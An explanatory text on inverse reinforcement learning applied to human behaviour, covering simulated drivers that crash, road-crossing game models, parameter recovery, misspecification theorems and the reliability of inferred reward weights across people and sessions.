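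Siebinga and colleagues fixed the shapes of these features beforehand and fitted only the four weights. They fitted the weights separately for each lane change, so each simulated driver, or agent, learned from a single manoeuvre.

The fitting failed for 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes. The slope-and-curvature approximation takes the logarithm of a number that must be positive, and in these cases the number became negative. The researchers found that this could happen when the algorithm tried a positive weight on the speed feature, which would mean that the driver liked being away from the desired speed. In 97% of the failed cases, the likelihood at the start of the search pushed the speed weight in the positive direction at least ten times as strongly as it pushed any other weight. This happened in none of the 100 successful cases they checked. The highest recorded speed may be a poor measure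 of a driver's desired speed. The researchers did not try forcing the weight to be negative, which might have prevented the failures.

They then placed each of the 3,279 fitted agents where its human had started, in the same traffic, and let it drive for the same length of time. They compared first which manoeuvre the agent and the human made, then how they made it. An average distance between their paths would have hidden the most serious errors, because an agent that hits a car in the next lane may be only slightly to one side of where the human drove. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) judged its simulated drivers largely by likelihood and by closeness to the human path, neither of which counts crashes.

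For the first stage, the software assigned each simulated trip to one category. A trip with a collision counted as a collision whatever else happened, and a trip where the agent left the road counted as off-road even if the agent had also changed lanes.

| Manoeuvre | Agents | Share of agents | Share of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
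| Followed the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

These results come from conditions that favoured the model. Each agent drove in the same scene from which its weights were inferred, whereas a self-driving car would need predictions for new scenes. The agents were also given the exact future path of every neighbouring car. The researchers had chosen the feature shapes partly by checking which made agents behave most sensibly on the first 15 lane changes. The table also leaves out the failed fits. If these are counted as failures to reproduce the human's manoeuvre, the model succeeded in 24% of cases.

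The second stage compared the safety margins of humans and agents. Time to collision is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At the moment of changing lane, its inverse averaged 0.19 per second for humans and 0.47 for agents, which correspond to times of about 5 and 2 seconds. The time gap, which is the distance divided by the car's own speed, averaged 1.05 seconds for humans and 0.85 for agents. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. The agents that changed lane therefore did so roughly as humans do, but with less margin. Those that stayed behind the car ahead tended to close in on it, whereas human drivers vary their distance around a preferred gap.

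*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general rule for how bad a mismatch must be before the model has to change. Siebinga and colleagues also set no threshold, because the acceptable error depends on the self-driving car that uses the predictions. Still, a car that predicted crashes for a quarter of nearby vehicles would keep taking unnecessary evasive action.

### Which part failed?

Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of the simulated trips to find out what had gone wrong. They identified two main causes but did not count how many trips each explained.

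One was that the reward sometimes gave the agent no reason to do what the human did. A driver might squeeze into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a lorry far ahead. That manoeuvre pays off many seconds later, but the agents planned only five video frames ahead, or 0.2 seconds. In that time, a car travelling straight ahead at the average speed in the data covers about 6 metres, and steering as hard as the simulation allowed would move it about 3 centimetres sideways. An agent's plan therefore took in the immediate penalty for approaching the cars on its left, but none of the benefit of passing the lorry.

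The other, more surprising cause was a low inferred weight on collisions. Many of the agents that crashed had learned from drivers who moved close to a car in the left lane, into the area covered by the collision feature. The size of that area was fixed, so the algorithm could explain the move only by giving collisions a low weight. The agent then had no reason to change lane, because doing so would still bring it closer to the other car. It stayed where it was and, with little penalty for colliding, ran into the vehicle ahead. The human drivers had changed lane safely, so it would be badly wrong to read the low weight as a sign that they hardly minded crashing.

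Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the features. They argue that distance is the wrong measure of danger and time to collision would be better, since drivers accept small gaps when the cars are moving at similar speeds. They expect more data per driver to help only slightly. They say the same features with hand-chosen weights would probably have produced lane changes at the wrong moment, and fitting the weights turned some of those errors into crashes.

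Their explanation of the crashes is convincing, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the features from that of the rest of the model. They list the short planning horizon as a limitation and leave longer ones to future work. A longer horizon might have let an agent with a low collision weight account for the benefit of overtaking, or it might have changed the fitted weights.

The horizon and the reward are also hard to tell apart. The same lane change might come from a far-sighted driver with a simple reward or from a short-sighted driver whose reward includes a bonus for being in a lane with a clear road ahead. Potential shaping could add such a bonus without changing the behaviour of an agent that plans to the end of the trip. For an agent that looks only h steps ahead, shaping leaves a term γʰΦ(s_h) in the total, where s_h is the last situation the agent considers. Different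 actions can lead to different s_h, so this term can change which action the agent chooses.

The choice model is a third possible cause. The fitting procedure allowed for human imperfection, but the simulated agents always took the action with the highest reward over their horizon, so the test checks the fitted reward combined with perfect short-term optimisation. Strictly, a posterior predictive check should simulate from the fitted model, including its noise, and should draw many sets of weights, whereas Siebinga and colleagues used only the best one. They suggest adding randomness to the agents' choices, but this might not reduce the number of crashes.

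Philosophers of science call this the Quine–Duhem problem. A theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, one can always blame an assumption instead of the theory. Gelman and Shalizi mention that looking for evidence that bears on each assumption separately partly answers the problem. On the motorway, one could keep the features and lengthen the horizon, or keep the horizon and replace distance with time to collision. Until someone does that, the failure rules out only the combination. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* is similarly cautious, treating a failed simulation as grounds for rejecting a model, or one mechanism in it, "in that form".

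### Crossing the road better than people do

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing one assumption at a time. The researchers modelled 52 adults playing a computer game in which the player had 30 seconds to guide a figure across roads full of traffic. At each step the player could wait or move in one of four directions. The researchers fitted a separate reward to each participant and held out eight of the game's maps for testing. On those maps, participants got across in 51.9% of attempts, hit a car in 45.0% and ran out of time in the rest.

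Kim and colleagues started from the 2017 method of Fu and colleagues, which assumes that people plan over the whole episode. The new method trains four planners on one shared reward. The planners add up reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate of later reward, so their horizon is less abrupt than the one on the motorway. The method then mixes the planners in proportions that depend on the situation. Of two variants built from the same reward and planners, one uses only the five-step planner and the other keeps the mixture fixed throughout each attempt. The comparison also included a direct imitator and a simple rule based on time to collision.

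The table shows each model's held-out likelihood and its results when it played the game by itself. Each simulated rate is the participants' average plus the model's average deviation from it.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood per action (lower is better) | Most likely action was correct | Simulated success | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | none | none | 51.9% | 45.0% |
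| Direct imitation | 0.95 | 68.9% | 38.3% | 61.6% |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.17 | 48.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Reward, planning over the whole episode | 15.67 | 54.9% | 78.9% | 19.9% |
| Reward, five-step planner | 2.11 | 61.0% | 62.1% | 37.1% |
| Reward, mixture fixed for each attempt | 1.66 | 61.7% | 64.2% | 35.3% |
| Reward, mixture varying with the situation | 1.58 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 40.2% |

The two kinds of test give very different results for the time-to-collision rule. It beats every model with an inferred reward on likelihood. Its overall action frequencies are also close to those of participants, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points across the five actions. But it waits and moves at the wrong moments and almost never gets across. The model with the varying mixture does best on simulated success, though its likelihood is worse than that of both the rule and the imitator.

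The likelihoods of the reward-based models are poor in absolute terms too. Guessing each of the five actions with equal probability would score log 5, or 1.61. Only the varying mixture scores better, and only slightly, even though its most likely action is correct nearly two-thirds of the time. When it is wrong, it must often have given the actual action a very low probability. Poor absolute performance is easy to miss when a paper compares models mainly with one another. *ŵ=.2, â=.8, ĉ=.6*, a comment on models of a gambling task, makes the general case for checking absolute performance before drawing conclusions about psychological processes.

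All four reward-based models got across more often than the participants they were modelling. The gap was 27 percentage points with whole-episode planning and 8 with the varying mixture. These gaps count as errors because the models were meant to reproduce what participants did, including their collisions, rather than to play well.

Part of the excess probably comes from the planning assumption. The old and new methods inferred similar rewards, which correlated at about 0.75 on average within participants. Rewards from two runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80, so switching methods changed the reward only a little more than retraining did. Yet simulated success fell from 78.9% to 59.7%, much closer to the human rate. The three models that share the same reward and planners differ by less than five points, so most of the improvement must have come from something they have in common,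 such as their shorter planning.

The excess may also come from a reward based on the game itself, which Kim and colleagues added at the end of each training attempt. Agents received up to 100 points for getting across, depending on the time left, and a penalty for a collision or for running out of time. They were therefore trained to pursue the game's goal as well as the reward inferred from the participant, so the simulations do not test the inferred reward alone. All the reward-based models received this addition, so comparing them cannot show how much of their success it explains.

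Results also depend on how a researcher turns probabilities into actions. The imitator in the table sampled its actions from the probabilities it had learned, and it got across 38.3% of the time. When it always took its most likely action instead, it got across 59.4% of the time. This change moved its success rate from below the participants' to above it, without altering what the model had learned. The motorway agents always took the best action they could find, so some of their errors may also have come from how the researchers ran them.

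Results for individual participants are much less certain, because each had only eight attempts on the test maps. Kim and colleagues calculate that even a model with exactly the right success rate for each person would miss the observed rates by 12.2 points on average. The varying mixture missed by 17.8 points and the imitator by 19.0, so the test can hardly distinguish between them for individuals. The direction of the errors is clearer. In the training run they analysed in most detail, whole-episode planning overestimated the success rate for 46 of the 52 participants, and the varying mixture overestimated it for 34.

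## Tracking a moving target: can the method recover rewards that are known?

When simulated drivers crash, the fitting may be at fault. Even if its model of the driver is correct, an algorithm can return the wrong weights because there is too little data, the task reveals too little about the reward, or the code has a bug. Parameter recovery checks for these problems. Researchers choose rewards, simulate people who have them, and test whether the algorithm can infer those rewards from the simulated behaviour.

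### Fit, simulate, refit

*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, a study of an implicit attitude test, describes the procedure in four steps. Researchers fit the model to real participants' responses, simulate new responses from the fitted values, refit the model to the simulated responses, and compare the new fitted values with the original ones.

For the driver who turned left on 73 of 100 mornings, a model with a single weight, for turning left, and a noise scale of 1 gives a fitted weight of log(73/27), or 0.99. A simulated driver with that weight might turn left 78 times in one run of 100 mornings and 68 times in the next, and refitting would give weights of 1.27 and 0.75. Over many runs, the refitted weights centre close to the true value, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A hundred mornings are therefore enough to show that the driver favours the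 left turn, but not to tell a weight of 0.8 from one of 1.2.

Researchers usually repeat this for many simulated people and report the correlation between true and recovered values. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* uses a common grading, in which a correlation below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.9 is excellent. But a high correlation can hide a bias. An algorithm that always returned half the true weight would have a correlation of 1. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) therefore recommends plotting the recovered values against the true ones. *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* reports that recovery was generally accurate for a model of how patients sort cards, but tended to underestimate medium and high sensitivity to reward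 and punishment.

Wilson and Collins also advise checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with one another. If the true values were unrelated, a correlation among the recovered ones means the algorithm is trading one parameter off against another. Their advice doesn't include interval coverage, which matters for any method that reports uncertainty. If the algorithm gives a 95% interval for each weight, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

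The results depend on which parameter values the researcher simulates. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 people who each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The model had a learning rate and a softmax parameter β, the inverse of the noise scale. They recovered β well when it was between 1 and 10, but outside that range both β and the learning rate were harder to recover. When β is very high, the simulated people nearly always choose whichever machine seems better, so raising β further hardly changes their behaviour.

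For this reason they suggest simulating the range of values found in real participants. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* did this by drawing its simulated values from distributions fitted to participants' estimates. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* instead drew values for 200 simulated agents from deliberately broad distributions. Broad ranges help show where a method fails, but they can also raise the correlation, because people who differ a lot are easier to tell apart.

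### Following a blob with a mouse

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied the approach to a task in which people use a mouse to keep a cursor on a blurred blob that moves randomly across a noisy background. Psychologists like such tasks because a few minutes of tracking can replace hundreds of tedious yes-or-no judgements about what a person can see. But a lagging cursor is hard to interpret, because the person may see the blob poorly or may not think keeping up is worth the effort.

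The model represents this trade-off as a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

cost = Σ (distance from blob)² + c · (size of movement)²

The sum runs over every moment of the trial. The weight on distance is fixed, so the effort cost c is the only part of the reward to infer. A person with c = 0 moves the cursor straight to wherever the blob seems to be, and a person with a high c makes smaller movements and lags behind. The other parameters describe how precisely the person sees the blob and the cursor, how variable their movements are, and how they believe the blob moves. The researcher can see the blob and the cursor but not what the person perceived, so the likelihood averages over everything they might have perceived.

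Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each a special case of the next. The simplest, the Kalman filter, includes only perception and assumes the cursor is where the person thinks the blob is. The "optimal actor" adds variability in movement, the "bounded actor" adds the penalty for effort, and the "subjective actor" adds beliefs about the blob's motion that may be wrong.

The recovery test used 200 sets of parameters that produced realistic tracking, with 2, 5 and 10 minutes of data simulated from the subjective actor for each set. With 2 minutes of data, the 95% interval for perceptual uncertainty (how imprecisely the person sees the blob) ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. By comparison, simulations of a conventional test with 800 judgements, which take about 20 minutes, gave an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. These figures show how wide the intervals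 are, but not how often they contain the true value. They also apply only to perceptual uncertainty, and other parameters, such as the effort cost, may be recovered less well.

Straub and Rothkopf also tested what happens when the fitted model is wrong. They simulated 20 datasets from each of the two richest models, varying the effort costs and movement variability, then fitted all four models to the data. The two models without an effort cost overestimated perceptual uncertainty. The Kalman filter, which also lacks movement variability, overestimated it more, because it had no other parameter that could account for a lagging or unsteady cursor.

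### The same people in a separate test

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which three people tracked blobs at six levels of contrast. The subjective actor predicted their tracking far better than the Kalman filter did. In simulations, the way its cursor followed the blob's changes in speed correlated at 0.86 with the human pattern, compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter. The fits also suggest that the three people differed in how much they minded effort, and that two of them expected the blob to keep moving in the same direction, although it had no tendency to do so.

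The same three people had also taken a conventional perceptual test with the same blobs, in which they judged positions shown in two successive intervals. This gave a second measurement of perceptual uncertainty that did not depend on the tracking model. Across contrast levels, the two measurements correlated at more than 0.88 for every participant and for both models, but the tracking estimate was larger by the factors shown in the table.

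| Model | Five higher contrasts, as first published | Five higher contrasts, corrected | Lowest contrast, as first published | Lowest contrast, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.73 | 3.46 | 2.93 | 5.87 |
| Subjective actor | 1.20 | 2.39 | 2.20 | 4.40 |

The corrected figures come from Straub and Rothkopf's *Correction* (2024). Their code had multiplied the results of the conventional test by √2 instead of dividing them by it. They say that correcting this did not qualitatively change any conclusion, and the subjective actor still comes closer than the Kalman filter. But an estimate that had seemed 20% too high turned out to be more than twice the separate measurement, which is much weaker support for the method.

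The recovery test did not reveal this discrepancy. For simulated people, 2 minutes of tracking was enough to estimate perceptual uncertainty to within about 30% of the true value, so imprecise fitting is unlikely to explain a factor of 2.39. Either real people do something that the model leaves out, or the two tasks measure somewhat different things. Straub and Rothkopf point out that conventional perceptual tests often disagree with one another too. For the lowest contrast, they suggest that people may have given up following a blob they could still see, or that the visual system may combine information over a longer time when contrast is low.

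The study had no separate measurement of the effort cost, so nobody knows whether that estimate is off by a similar factor. This matters because *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, adopts the tracking method partly to measure "internal behavioral costs". It cites evidence that physical effort feels more costly to people with major depression. A patient who lost interest in the blob would also let the cursor lag. Fitting a model with no parameter for boredom might well give a high estimate of effort cost, much as fitting the Kalman filter gave an estimate of poor eyesight.

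### Weights that more data cannot recover

Some parameters are impossible to recover even when the model is exactly right. Under the softmax rule, the choice between two streets depends on the difference between their rewards divided by the noise scale:

| Weight on quiet street | Weight on busy street | Noise scale | Difference divided by noise | Probability of quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
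| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |

Suppose a researcher simulates a driver from the first row and lets the algorithm fit both the weights and the noise scale. The algorithm may return the second row, or weights of 200 and 100 with a noise scale of 100. All of these have the same likelihood, however many mornings the researcher simulates, so the algorithm can recover only the ratio of each weight to the noise scale.

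The usual convention of setting the noise scale to 1 avoids this, but it can cause a recovery test to miss the problem. If the simulated drivers also have a noise scale of 1, the algorithm recovers the correct weights and appears to pass. But real drivers may differ in how noisy they are. A driver from the third row cares twice as much about quiet as a driver from the first, but is four times as noisy. With the noise scale set to 1, the algorithm would return the fourth row for this driver, and the researcher would conclude that the driver cares half as much about quiet as the first.

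Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong noise scale doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the inferred reward still correctly ranks ways of driving by how well they would suit this driver. But the wrong scale does matter when comparing the strength of preferences between people, or between patients and healthy volunteers.

Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose every quiet street in a town is narrow and every busy one is wide. If the true weights are 1.5 for quiet and 0.5 for narrow, a quiet street is worth 2 more than a busy one, and the driver chooses it 88% of the time. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 predict the same choices, as does any other pair that adds up to 2. If the features overlap only partly, the individual weights can be recovered in principle, but the estimates are imprecise, and a run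 that overestimates the weight for quiet will tend to underestimate the weight for narrow. Wilson and Collins recommend looking for this trade-off. If the town then opens a wide, quiet street next to a narrow, busy one, the original weights predict that the driver will take the quiet street 73% of the time, while the swapped weights predict 27%.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such cases through the curvature of the fitting problem, which measures how much behaviour changes when the reward changes in a given direction. Where the curvature is zero, as it is for potential shaping, more demonstrations in the same environment will not help. Their algorithm therefore collects the next demonstrations in whichever available environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.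 In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

A recovery test can guide the same decision before anyone collects data. If tests with simulated drivers show that quiet and narrowness can't be separated on a town's streets, the researcher can combine the two into one weight or find another town.

### Simulated people obey the model

A more basic limit of a recovery test is that the simulated people choose exactly as the model assumes. Wilson and Collins call even successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the processes behind real behaviour are likely to be much more complex than any model.

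Researchers can't use recovery to choose between Rewards A and B from the two-street example. A researcher who models only streets will recover A from simulated drivers who follow A, and one who models only turns will recover B from simulated drivers who follow B. Recovery is therefore evidence about the fitting procedure and the task design. By itself, it supports none of the three claims about a real person, not even that the reward predicts behaviour. Failed recovery is more informative, because if the algorithm can't recover a weight from ideal data, researchers can't trust its estimate of that weight for a real driver.

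How much this matters depends on how much an error in the model of people affects the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the assumed behaviour is to the true behaviour.

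Their example amounts to someone setting a dial between 0 and 1. The researcher sees one setting, at 1, and infers that the person likes high settings. In fact the person likes low settings, but also has an extreme preference for a tiny range around 1. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the unusual preference has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

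The encouraging theorem puts a ceiling on the average error:

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/κ) · D

Here θ is the true set of weights, θ̂ is the inferred set, and D measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations they encounter. κ reflects how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best values. The theorem requires κ to be greater than zero, which excludes features that always vary together, and it assumes that a single reward fits best. Because the bound is on the squared error, D must fall to a quarter to halve the maximum error in the weights.

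Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will steadily improve the inferred reward. Strictly, a better model lowers only the upper bound on the error in that reward, and the error itself could still rise for a while. For example, two mistakes in a model may cancel out, so correcting only one makes the inferred reward worse.

In their simulated maze experiments, they gave the demonstrator a bias, such as underestimating the chance of slipping or caring too little about later rewards, while the algorithm assumed unbiased behaviour. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the difference between the actual and assumed behaviour shrank, and small differences led to small errors.

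They also collected human data from *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward parameter to be inferred was the pad's horizontal position, which the researchers knew, so this is a rare case of real behaviour with a known answer. Ten people played, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a single imitator on everyone's play and used it as the demonstrator. They then inferred the pad's position, assuming models of the demonstrator that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitator itself, with mixtures of the two in between. The error shrank as the assumed model got closer to the imitator.

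This is encouraging, but the test was easy. It involved one number, and pooling ten people into one imitator removed the differences between them. The assumed models also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas psychologists refining a model of human behaviour don't know which direction that is.

### When the discount factor is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate reach a gloomier conclusion. In 2022 they studied which errors a choice model can have and still guarantee a usable reward. If "usable" means ranking all policies correctly, the softmax model can have the wrong noise scale but no other error. If it only means identifying the best policy, one version of softmax, which assumes that people plan as if their later choices will be perfect, works for almost any pattern of mistakes. The condition is that people choose the best action more often than any other in every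 situation. A driver who usually takes the worse street out of habit would break this condition.

Neither guarantee holds if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. Their distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

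Suppose a driver is indifferent between going straight to work and going by way of a café, so a reward of zero everywhere is correct. The driver's discount factor is 0.89, but the researcher assumes 0.90. Under that assumption, a reward of 900 for driving to the café and −1,000 for driving on to work fits as well as zero, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. At the driver's real discount factor, the same reward makes the detour worth 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, so a driver maximizing it would always take the detour.

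The example needs enormous rewards that almost cancel, and few researchers would believe such a fit. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat the guarantee. Considering a smaller set of rewards might exclude such pairs, but the set must still contain the true reward.

They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best reward, which most real problems lack, and for measuring error by the distance between weights. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but rank every route in opposite orders. This criticism is fair, but most studies of people infer only a handful of weights, which is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting than to one that allows every conceivable reward. Their ceiling is informative for such studies if the weights can be told apart and the choice model is nearly right. A recovery test can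 check only the first condition. More recently, Villin and colleagues found that their own guarantees for linear rewards still hold under errors such as a wrong noise scale, with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed behaviour.

Researchers can also test for this sensitivity directly. They can refit the data with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 to see how much the weights change, or simulate people with one model and fit a different model to the simulated data, as Straub and Rothkopf did. These checks take little work and can show that a result is fragile, but they cover only the alternatives researchers think to try.

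It would be better to learn the choice model from the data as well, but *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, in general, one cannot infer both a person's reward and the way they act on it from their behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* instead learns the link between reward and behaviour from training demonstrations. These must come from people whose rewards are already known and who act on their rewards in the same way as the person under study.

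## Drivers, Twitter users and dam operators: do inferred rewards agree across people and over time?

A recovery test repeats the fitting on simulated people, whose rewards never change. Researchers can also repeat the fitting on real people and check whether the inferred rewards agree between two sessions with the same person, between different people on the same task, or between separate datasets. Disagreement means something different in each case. Two drivers may want different things, but if one driver's weights change completely within two weeks, those weights are a poor guide to what that driver will do next month.

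### Ten drivers, 14 Twitter accounts and one dam

In 2021, a team of machine-learning researchers used one algorithm, Σ-GIRL, to infer rewards from three kinds of behaviour: driving on a simulated motorway, retweeting on Twitter, and releasing water from Lake Como in Italy. The algorithm first trains an imitator on the recorded choices. It then estimates how each feature's total would change if the imitator behaved slightly differently, and looks for weights that make these changes cancel out:

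w₁∇ψ₁ + w₂∇ψ₂ + … = 0

Here ψ₁ is the average total of the first feature, and ∇ψ₁ is how that total responds to small changes in the imitator's parameters. If the weighted changes did not cancel, the person could have collected more reward by acting slightly differently. They would also cancel for someone behaving as badly as possible, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is best. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The algorithm needs only the records, which matters for Twitter, where nobody can rerun the environment.

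Ten people each made 50 motorway trips of 40 seconds. Every tenth of a second, they could move left, move right or stay in lane, while software controlled their speed. The reward had three features, all penalties. One applied whenever the driver could have moved into a free lane on the right, another applied to each lane change, and the last grew as the car ahead got closer. The last feature also stood for speed, because the software braked behind slow cars. The team asked the algorithm to sort the drivers into four groups, each with its own reward:

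| Drivers in group | Weight on free right lane | Weight on lane changes | Weight on car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The three drivers in the first row kept right and overtook slow cars, and the five in the second row rarely used the right-hand lane. The other two never moved left.

The team had no true weights to check the inferred ones against, so it trained an artificial driver on each group's reward and compared its score with the human drivers' scores. Members of a group generally scored close to the artificial driver, and non-members scored worse. But the algorithm had chosen each reward to suit that group's members, so this result was likely even if the groups were not very meaningful. For the largest group, the artificial driver scored worst of all, which the team attributes to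 a training failure.

The team also grouped the drivers by their average feature totals, without inferring a reward. Of the 13 pairs of drivers who share an inferred reward, only five are also grouped together by feature totals. The team argues that people can pursue the same reward in different ways, and that its algorithm identifies the shared reward despite these differences. That is possible, but under the softmax rule two drivers with the same reward, noise and beliefs would behave alike. The drivers in these pairs may behave differently because they want things that the three features leave out.

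The Twitter data covered 14 accounts over three months. The researchers did not know which tweets each user had seen, so they assumed a 1% chance of seeing each tweet from an account the user followed. The features were the popularity of what the user retweeted, the number of recent retweets, and the time since the last one. For one group of four accounts, the inferred weights were 0.56 on popularity and 0.44 on time, and for a group of six, the weight on time was 0.65. For the remaining four, the weight on popularity was 0.78, and the team found that these were mostly commercial accounts, such as companies and bots, which followed few others. This match between group and account type is better evidence than the driving scores, because the algorithm had no information about who owned the accounts. However, it rests on a handful of accounts, interpreted by people who already knew the grouping.

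The Lake Como records ran from 1946 to 2010. The operator had to balance downstream farms' need for water against the risks of flood and drought. Over the whole period, the inferred weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for supply and 0.19 for drought. The team checked this against earlier calculations of the best available trade-offs between floods and supply, and found that the historical releases did favour flood control.

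The team then let the weights change over time. From 1960 to 1988, supply had the largest weight, at 0.47, and floods had 0.33. From 1989 to 2002, floods had 0.94. From 2003, drought had 0.59, supply had 0.41 and floods had zero. These changes fit the history of the lake, which had a record flood in 1987 and severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But the data did not determine the number of periods. The team considered four or five suitable and chose five as the easiest to interpret, so the match with history partly results from that choice. The team also asks why the flood period starts in 1989 rather than the year after the flood.

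### The same person in two sessions

Test–retest reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result for the same person on different occasions. Psychologists often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, calculate as a share of the variance:

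ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Suppose researchers infer, in each of two sessions, how much weight each of many drivers gives to quiet streets. The drivers' average weights have a variance of 3, and each driver's weight fluctuates around its average with a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The table shows how the ICC changes if the drivers are more similar, or if practice raises every driver's weight by 2 before the second session.

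| Case | Variance between drivers | Variance from the shift between sessions | Variance within drivers | Consistency ICC | Agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied drivers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Similar drivers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Varied drivers, all weights rise by 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The consistency version of the ICC ignores a shift that affects everyone equally, while the agreement version treats it as error. In the second row, the ICC is low even though the fluctuations are no larger than in the first, so a low ICC may mean only that the people in the sample were alike.

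Psychologists have retested many parameters of decision models, including weights on reward and effort much like those in IRL. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, had 115 people repeat five tasks after two weeks. Reliability averaged 0.426 when they fitted each session separately and compared the results. It averaged 0.635 when they estimated the correlation between sessions inside a single model, which allows for the imprecision of each person's estimates. The higher figure better reflects the stability of the underlying trait, but anyone using one person's weights must still rely on the imprecise estimates.

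Other estimates of stability over time vary widely. Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, retested 72 volunteers on trade-offs between reward, effort and punishment after four weeks, and most of the correlations were above 0.5. *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict* reports ICCs of 0.70 and 0.57 for two parameters after a year. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, the ICC for how strongly people favoured the option that seemed more valuable was 0.473 in one gambling task and 0.105 in another, both over six weeks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found large differences in stability among 358 measures of people's appetite for risk. Researchers therefore can't assume that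 a weight is stable because a similar one was stable in a different task or analysis.

### Putting weights on a common scale

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it describes, so researchers must fix the scale before comparing weights. Σ-GIRL scales the weights to add up to 1, so weights of 2 and 1 become 0.67 and 0.33, as do weights of 4 and 2. A weight can therefore fall even when the person minds that feature as much as before. If an operator's concern about floods stays at 1 while concern about drought rises from 1 to 3, the flood weight drops from 0.50 to 0.25.

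The weights also depend on the units of the features. In the driving study, each lane change counted as 30 units because it lasted 30 time steps. The driver in the last row of the table had weights of 0.81 on lane changes and 0.19 on ignoring a free right lane. If the team had counted each lane change as 1 unit, the same reward would have had weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It is more useful to compare how much of one feature offsets the other. One lane change lowered this driver's inferred reward by 0.81 × 30 = 24.3, as much as ignoring a free right lane for 128 time steps, or about 13 seconds. This equivalence doesn't depend on the units or the overall scale of the reward, so researchers can compare it between drivers.

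For the Twitter data, the team divided each tweet's popularity by the average for that user's tweets. One unit of popularity might therefore mean ten likes for one account and ten thousand for another, so two users with equal weights may not care equally about likes. The Twitter weights cannot meaningfully be compared with the driving weights, because they share no features.

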